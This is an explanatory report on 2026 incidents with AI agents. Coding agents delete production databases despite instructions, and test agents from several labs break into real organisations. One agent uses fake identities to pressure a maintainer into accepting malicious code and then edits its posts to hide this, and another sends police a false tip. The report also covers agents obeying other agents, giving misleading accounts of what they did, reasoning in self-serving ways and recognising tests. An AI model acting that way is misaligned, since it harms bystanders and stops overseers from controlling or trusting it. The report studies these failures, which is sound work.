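Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane had each stated a limit in words, but in each case the agent was technically able to cross it. Crane concluded that such instructions are advisory and that the systems an agent acts on must enforce the limits. Replit and Railway reached much the same conclusion when they changed their products.

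Crane and Grigorev noticed within minutes, but the deletions had already finished. Recovery depended on having a copy out of the agent's reach, and both men got their data back from a copy they had not known about. Others may not be able to recover this way. A later Railway customer, who had lost data through a command inside the database, asked for the help that PocketOS had received. Someone replied in the forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, that the two situations were very different, because the agent in the PocketOS case had deleted a whole volume, which Railway's safeguards covered.

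The agents' own explanations deserve little weight as evidence. Crane's post prominently features a written "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken, and Lemkin published similar admissions. When asked why it did something, a language model produces a plausible answer, whether or not that answer describes what caused the action. Replit's agent was just as definite when it wrongly called the rollback impossible.

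### Were these ordinary access-control failures?

People often reply that the agents were incidental. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* blamed Grigorev's loss on improper supervision, and a careless employee with the same access could have done the same damage.

Railway's support forum provides good evidence for this. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer trying to fix a fault deleted the wrong live volume through the same interface. The customer's post, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), describes the deletion as the customer's own mistake and does not mention an agent. Railway's staff replied that the deletion was permanent. *9 seconds* (mhsu2112), an analysis of the PocketOS case, likewise found that the power to destroy the database existed before the agent did, and that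 anyone with the token could have used it.

The reply is right about how to prevent the four deletions. Separate databases, a delay before deletion and independent backups protect against mistakes by tired employees as well as by agents.

It is less convincing as an explanation of why they happened. The customer on 13 April had decided to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, whereas nobody had asked PocketOS's agent to delete anything. Abdelwahab observed that a person who runs a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. Companies often give employees more access than they need and rely on their judgment to use it safely. An employee who had been told eleven times that the database was off limits might still have damaged it, but such carelessness would have been unusual.

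Delegation can also leave a person and an agent each with only part of the knowledge that one person doing the work would have had. Grigorev told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the live platform's list into that folder and then deleted everything on it. He knew what the list was but had not noticed where it had gone. The agent had put it there but kept acting as if the list in the folder still described the duplicates. The agent's judgment was sometimes better than his, though, since its advice to keep the two sites apart would have prevented the accident.

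A person who sent Railway the same request would have got the result just as quickly, so the nine seconds emphasized in the analysis by mhsu2112 are a weaker argument than they seem. The agent's speed mattered before the request, when a person might have hesitated or asked a colleague.

Better access control also takes extra work, and advice to set permissions properly assumes that users know how. Grigorev judged separate cloud accounts excessive for a project he runs alone, and accepted some remaining risk. Lemkin was building an app without a professional developer. Abdelwahab acknowledges that Railway designed its interface for engineers, while many of its newer customers arrive through an agent and have a much wider range of experience.

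The reply fails for the attack on Shambaugh, where the access control worked. A maintainer refused the contribution and no code got in. The harm came through a blog post, which anyone can publish. A resentful person could have written the same post, but would usually have had a reputation to protect, or at least have known what they were doing. The agent's operator was anonymous and has not been shown to have ordered the attack.

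### The limits of case reports

All five cases are public because somebody chose to write about them, often with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers and was inviting reporters to get in touch. Abdelwahab works for one of the companies Crane blamed, and his article also promotes its products. Grigorev's account of who was at fault is easier to trust because he blames himself.

Details also differ between accounts. Grigorev did not mention in his first account that he had turned off the permission prompts. SaaStr connects the eleven warnings with the code freeze, but in The Register's article Lemkin mentions them just after describing a database of 4,000 invented people, so they may have been about something else. Early reports can overstate the damage too. The first posts about Replit and PocketOS suggested that both losses were permanent, but neither was.

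No outsider has examined complete logs of these events. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) reviewed the public record of the Replit, Cursor and DataTalks.Club cases. In each case, the record documents the destructive action, but no single document establishes under what rules anyone had authorised it. Solozobov gives the Cursor report less weight because it is anonymous and comes from a user. The analysis by mhsu2112 relied on public material and help from two AI models. Its author calls the findings provisional and argues for independent investigators.

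It is also uncertain how far the agent in the matplotlib case acted alone. 404 Media warned that much of the supposed agent activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, was clearly human. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, files Shambaugh's posts under incident 1373 with a title that describes the attack as alleged.

Counting the entries in incident databases would not give an accident rate. Gomez, Harré and colleagues note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) that databases and regulations differ on whether a near miss counts and whether harm must have occurred, so their totals are not comparable. Nobody has also counted the uneventful runs by agents with similar access, which a rate would require. Four deletions would be a rate of one in 2,500 if there were 10,000 runs, but one in 2.5 million if there were 10 million. Any accidents that companies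 did not disclose would raise the rate.

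## Test agents that acted on real outside systems

Developers and government institutes run evaluations to test what a new model can do before it is released. In some evaluations, testers ask an agent to break into a computer so they can judge how useful the model would be to a criminal. They usually switch off the safeguards that block such work for ordinary customers, and rely on a sandbox or an invented network to keep the agent away from real systems. In 2026 that separation failed at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic also found smaller cases, some in its everyday internal use of Claude.

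These incidents are better documented than the business accidents because the testers kept transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning text. But the testers also wrote most of the public accounts, and OpenAI and Anthropic each published a fuller account weeks after its first.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, played a smaller part. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a service inside OpenAI's network to install software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had left out the protections it builds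 into its products. OpenAI was already using software to monitor the reasoning text in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. According to OpenAI's full technical report, published on 26 August, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took some private data. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users rely on, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators.

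Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to an alarm system that uses a language model to sort security signals. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers and finished in hours what it said would normally take days. The log held more than 17,000 events, and a later forensic timeline put the total at about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

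At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, and it reported the intrusion to the police. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert inside OpenAI's network led its staff to the ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

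OpenAI had already missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity then crashed the package service on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, although the people leading the response did not yet understand how much the agents had been communicating.

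OpenAI had received an alert and traced it to the right evaluation two weeks before the break-in. Faster detection would not have helped much on 27 June, because staff had no clear rule on when to stop a run. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

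The design of the evaluation helps explain why the agents went as far as attacking Hugging Face. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Many agents had already found the answer they needed, but they had read a public description of the test and inferred that the scoring would also check their method. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

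Some agents also treated other agents' instructions as authoritative. One paused after writing in its reasoning that the user had asked it to attack the exercise's target, not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Others read the same messages and refused to take part. One wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not."

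OpenAI found that the agents had used accounts on four services besides Hugging Face, and they had taken over an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Modal's platform "was not compromised in any way" and that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

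OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine in a fictional setting and retrieve secret information. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment. The prompt didn't specify which systems Claude could attack. It told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Nobody was monitoring the runs in real time.

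In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network of systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

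Anthropic began its search on 23 July and suspended all its cyber evaluations the same day. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything. In a later letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and whose job it was to check the logs. Anthropic had not answered this when first asked.

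On 9 September, Anthropic revised the count and its interpretation. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the records it reached.

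In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it attacked was part of the simulation. The September assessment concludes that this relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. To check, researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and altered the evidence in front of them:

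- Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- The internal research model kept attacking in most of the repeated runs, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.
- Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the biased reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes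 one such monitor, which stops an attempt to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI's agents began acting outside their test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement and while Anthropic was still reviewing its runs. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve challenges on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had not told the agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it assumed their training made such instructions unnecessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to succeed.

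AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Agents also sent files to real people, hoping they would run them, and one left public messages and account details that agents in other runs later used.

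On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then the activity had continued for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation itself. AISI published its account on 4 August, after notifying GitHub, which hosts the project. AISI found that the activity had caused no harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

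AISI could not establish whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged it likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. AISI later replayed the scenario to investigate this, and the next section describes the results.

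Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that AISI would have avoided the incident if it had changed its methods as soon as OpenAI disclosed what had happened at Hugging Face. AISI has since committed to monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run, and will no longer grant internet access by default.

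### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious events, whose real-world impact Anthropic called minimal. Claude ran commands on an outside server, reached data that required payment or a token, got around limits on its own web tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified them and briefed the White House, but did not name any of the organisations involved, partly at their request.

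On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips, which the Philadelphia police said was theirs. Haiku 4.5 wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the passage of Anthropic's report on Claude's instructions, which barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but did not forbid it to fill in and send a form.

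The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

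The false tip did less damage than the break-ins, but it is closer to everyday use of agents. Nobody had asked Haiku 4.5 to attack anything, and filling in web forms is a normal job for an agent. The list of prohibited actions was fairly sensible. Its author had thought about purchases and passwords but apparently not about a public form that police might act on.

### The incidents compared

| Incident | When the agents acted | Internet access | Who noticed | Public disclosure |
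|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8–19 July, with earlier signs from May | Blocked, except through an internal service | Hugging Face in the week of 13 July; OpenAI on 19 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | From January 2026 | Open by mistake; the prompt said there was none | Anthropic, in July and August | 30 July and 9 September |
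| AISI's cyber evaluation | 25–28 July | Open on purpose | AISI on 28 July; a maintainer rejected the code | 4 August |
| False tip to police | 18 July | Open; the task used live web pages | Anthropic, which told the police on 7 October | 9 October |

Martin told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." His explanation fits the three sets of cyber evaluations, but OpenAI's alert of 27 June shows that monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the alerts.

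Testers can't rely on the organisations their agents attack to raise the alarm either. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and the Philadelphia police had no reason to suspect that a piece of spam came from an AI developer. Even Hugging Face, an AI company with its own AI-based defences, could not identify the agents' owner. Its investigation and OpenAI's ran separately until the two companies compared credentials on 20 July.

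### Test conditions or the agents' own choices?

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of agents "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind these incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Mitchell connects the behaviour to an old problem in machine learning called reward hacking, where a system achieves its goal by a shortcut its designers did not want. She is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

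Much of the evidence supports her. In all the cyber evaluations, people had told the agents to break into something and had removed the usual safeguards. Anthropic's prompt gave Claude false information about its surroundings, some of AISI's prompts were faulty, and OpenAI set its agents many tasks that no model had solved. The conditions also greatly affected the agents' behavior. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold.

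Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, emphasises that under those conditions the agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. He also thinks it significant that several developers have had the same problem despite having "multibillion-dollar incentives to not make the models like this". Meta disclosed a similar case in August, in which a testing error gave a model internet access and the model then exploited a weakness at another company.

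Some details fit Mitchell's account less well. AISI asked its agents to solve a challenge on a simulated network, and nothing in that request called for creating fake identities or pressuring a volunteer. Some of the agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. At OpenAI, agents with the same kind of task and access behaved differently, and some declined to join the attack. Agents also do not always follow clear limits. In one internal case at OpenAI, a model opened a public contribution on GitHub although its instructions were to post its results only in the company's chat.

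OpenAI's investigation also identified training as a possible cause of the model's later behaviour. During a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to look for hidden files and test the limits of the available tools became more common, and the training process rewarded them. If training did contribute, people were also responsible through the way they trained the model, but correcting the instructions for one test would not remove the tendency.

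Hobbhahn's argument from several developers is weakened because they also tested their models in similar ways, so similar incidents could reflect similar tests as much as similar models. The differences between models in AISI's runs suggest that the problem is not equally severe in all of them, although there were too few runs to measure this well. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) compared the first OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures and found neither a common technical cause nor any basis for estimating how often such events recur. Hobbhahn accepts that the science is too immature to show whether the behaviour is inevitable.

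Mitchell and Hobbhahn would probably expect different results from an experiment that kept the task and the access the same but made the limits clearer. Anthropic's repeated runs are the closest to such an experiment, and their results were mixed. Opus 4.7 responded to signs that it lacked authorisation, so a better prompt might have prevented much of what it did. Mythos 5 mostly carried on despite clearer signs that the systems were real. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers gave the two models different kinds of clue.

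Each view leads to a different remedy. Properly sealed test networks would have prevented all of these incidents, whatever the models tried to do. But a company whose agent needs internet access can't seal it off, so it has to rely more on the agent's behaviour and on someone monitoring it.

### The "Level 2" rating

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank that had rehearsed a loss of control at an AI company in two tabletop exercises in 2025, rated the incidents on its own scale of warning levels. The scale runs from Level 0 (normal operation of AI systems) to Level 5 (a fundamental compromise of the means of controlling them). For IST, an indicator is a type of behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. Its indicators include deception, manipulation and unauthorised resource acquisition,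 in which a system obtains access or resources nobody gave it.

IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents at Level 2. An incident reaches that level when it moves from a test environment into a production environment and when several indications point to the same indicator. IST found unauthorised resource acquisition in all three incidents. It also found that in each case testers had disabled some safety filters, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

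The evidence for unauthorised access is strong, particularly at Hugging Face and the organisations that Claude broke into. The first criterion is harder to apply. IST writes that the incidents "manifested in deployment, not just in testing", but every agent involved was under test, and only the systems they attacked were in ordinary use. The rating makes sense if production means the victims' systems, but it does not show that agents behaved this way while working for customers.

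IST considered the AISI case the most worrying of the three, although it did the least damage, because the agent combined technical skill with the manipulation of a person. IST reported 17 unsanctioned actions in that case, 15 of them by Mythos 5, whereas AISI's own total is 19, but the difference does not affect the rating. IST published its assessment on 6 August, before OpenAI's full report and before Anthropic withdrew its more reassuring interpretation. Both later accounts give more reason to take the incidents seriously.

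Martin judged the incidents much less severe. He described the real-world harm as negligible and "arguably" zero, and stressed that the tests were highly artificial. His assessment understates the harm to Hugging Face, which had to rebuild parts of its systems, and to the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted. Anthropic had not yet disclosed the deletion when Martin wrote. He is right that none of the incidents came near a lasting loss of control. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, and OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on the day its investigation started.

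## How often agents go wrong in experiments and in use

The testers in the 2026 incidents knew how many runs they had carried out, so readers can calculate rough failure rates from their reports. In AISI's evaluation, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. Five of the seven models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them. A model that took such actions in 6.6% of its runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of taking none in 44 runs.

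Anthropic's first search of its own evaluations found a much lower rate, with unauthorised access to real organisations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, largely because they measure different things. AISI deliberately gave every agent internet access and counted any action outside the test, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. Anthropic's runs also probably included many in which the agent never came across a real system.

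Anthropic's later scan of about 481 million transcripts does not give a useful rate either, because 98% of them showed no sign that the agent could have reached an outside system. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the first stage of the scan, which checked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million transcripts.

### Agents that took orders from strangers

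*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. The team, from Northeastern University, Harvard, MIT and other institutions, set up the agents on OpenClaw, the program that also ran the matplotlib agent. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated machine, an email account and access to a shared chat server. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. Each agent had an owner, but anyone in the chat could talk to it.

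One researcher, who did not own the agent Ash, gave it a fictional password to keep secret and then asked it to delete the email that mentioned the password. Ash had very broad permissions but no tool for deleting a single email, so it took the much more destructive step of resetting its entire email setup, which the researcher had twice approved. Ash announced that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the online mailbox, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

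In other failures, agents disclosed information after only a polite or urgent request. The agent Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number in an email. When the same person asked for the whole email, Jarvis provided it, including the number, bank details and medical information.

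The paper describes eleven cases of failure and five in which the agents resisted, for instance by refusing to help forge an email. These counts don't give a failure rate, because the researchers could keep trying different approaches until one worked, and they chose which cases to write up. Shapira and colleagues state that they wanted to show that serious weaknesses exist, which takes only one example, and did not try to estimate how often those weaknesses lead to failures.

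The agents also showed little initiative. OpenClaw prompted them every 30 minutes to check for work, and they could schedule tasks for themselves. They rarely used either feature to pursue a goal, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act alone. Faults in the scheduling software explain some of this, but the researchers saw the same passivity after an update partly fixed them.

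### Replaying the UK test

Mitchell and Hobbhahn disagree about how far the test conditions explain the summer's incidents. One way to investigate this is to keep the task the same and change what the agent knows. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues did this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), using the run in which Mythos 5 pressured a volunteer software maintainer.

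A long task can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software around the model periodically replaces that text with a summary. The researchers generated such a summary from the original run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into it, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another AI system invented the responses of websites and tools, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

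With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still went on with the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. It attacked in only 3 of 25 runs when the summary also had a section with an instruction not to attack. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%.

A plain rule stopped most of the attacks, so AISI's decision to leave such a rule out of its original instructions mattered a great deal. But an agent that still needs the rule after sixteen indications that its target is a real bystander is not much use to a deployer who can't foresee every situation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that limits on a task usually appear in the initial instructions. A model might give them more weight there than in a summary of its own work.

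Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that doing so would harm a real person. This finding depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

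The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found some explicit thought about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs that contained an attack, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although a person who uses such tools would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly unsound argument, and every one that appeared supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, similar to the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in its own incidents.

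The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer really was a person, which made sound arguments for that conclusion easier to find than sound arguments for the opposite one. A better reason to accept the interpretation is that Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability can't explain them. The researchers suspect that training which rewards finished tasks is responsible, but they had no access to training details. They also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

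### A hundred simulated scenarios

To find out whether the July run was a one-off, the same team built 100 simulated cyber challenges and gave them to eight models. Each challenge named a permitted target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how far the agent went towards attacking somebody outside the exercise, such as the maintainer of a public software project. The most serious stage was an attempt to deliver malicious code.

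| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when the agent did not complete an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
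| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Mythos 5's 60% is nearly three times its 21% in the original evaluation, although the earlier figure counts any unsanctioned action and this one counts only the last stage of an attack. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting point. Every scenario began after the permitted approach had already failed, which is when an agent is most likely to take a shortcut. Agents face that situation far less often in a typical working day.

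The 0% rates for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier, or if it were more capable. The rates for OpenAI's models are consistent with this concern, rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because its runs often reached their length limit before finishing.

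Among Anthropic's models the trend is the opposite, and all the Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better. Anthropic found a similar improvement in a separate test, in which it put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026). The difference between the two newer models is negligible, since it would take about 120,000 independent scenarios per model to establish reliably that 3.1% is lower than 3.3%.

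### Models that recognise a test

The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer Claude models are also better at noticing that someone is testing them. Across AISI's 100 scenarios, only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included reasoning that raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given (AISI, 2026). Later Claude models raised the possibility far more often, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered it in 96% of cases. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic accepts that this suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

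A little algebra shows why. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of runs, and misbehaves at a rate *a* when it suspects one and *b* when it does not. The tester observes

observed rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

If a model suspects a test in 90% of runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 30% of the rest, its observed rate of misbehavior is 3%. A model that misbehaves in 3% of runs whether or not it suspects a test has the same observed rate. In ordinary work, where suspicion might be rare, the first model could misbehave ten times as often as the second.

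Comparing runs in which a model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't would help but not settle the matter. The scenarios that arouse suspicion may also be the ones where misbehaving is most obviously wrong. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. When AISI's researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, though it had mentioned one unprompted in only 2% of runs. Some of that gap may arise because the question prompted the model to look for a purpose.

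Suspicion can also raise the figures, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may conclude that an attack harms nobody and attack more often than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of the scenarios, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may therefore overstate the risk, and AISI left it out of the replay of the July run for this reason.

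Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers not disregard misconduct just because the model thinks it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this recommendation, because Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as invented characters. Some models also suspect a simulation during ordinary use, when their misconduct can still hurt people.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on its own research platform and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

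XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the newer models' scores. AISI says its data can't separate the two. The newer models usually explained their restraint by writing that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is what good training should produce, but a model that had recognized an alignment test might well write the same thing.

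### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers use test results like these to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from milder misalignment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low". A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the previous rating was "very low".

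METR agreed with the rating but not with much of the argument for it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

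Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. Because Anthropic could have blocked the review, its criticisms are more credible than praise would have been.

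If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, the risk could rise as models become more capable. METR examined capability more directly, and with much greater access to Anthropic's data, in its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review, published in November, covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research itself. METR again agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

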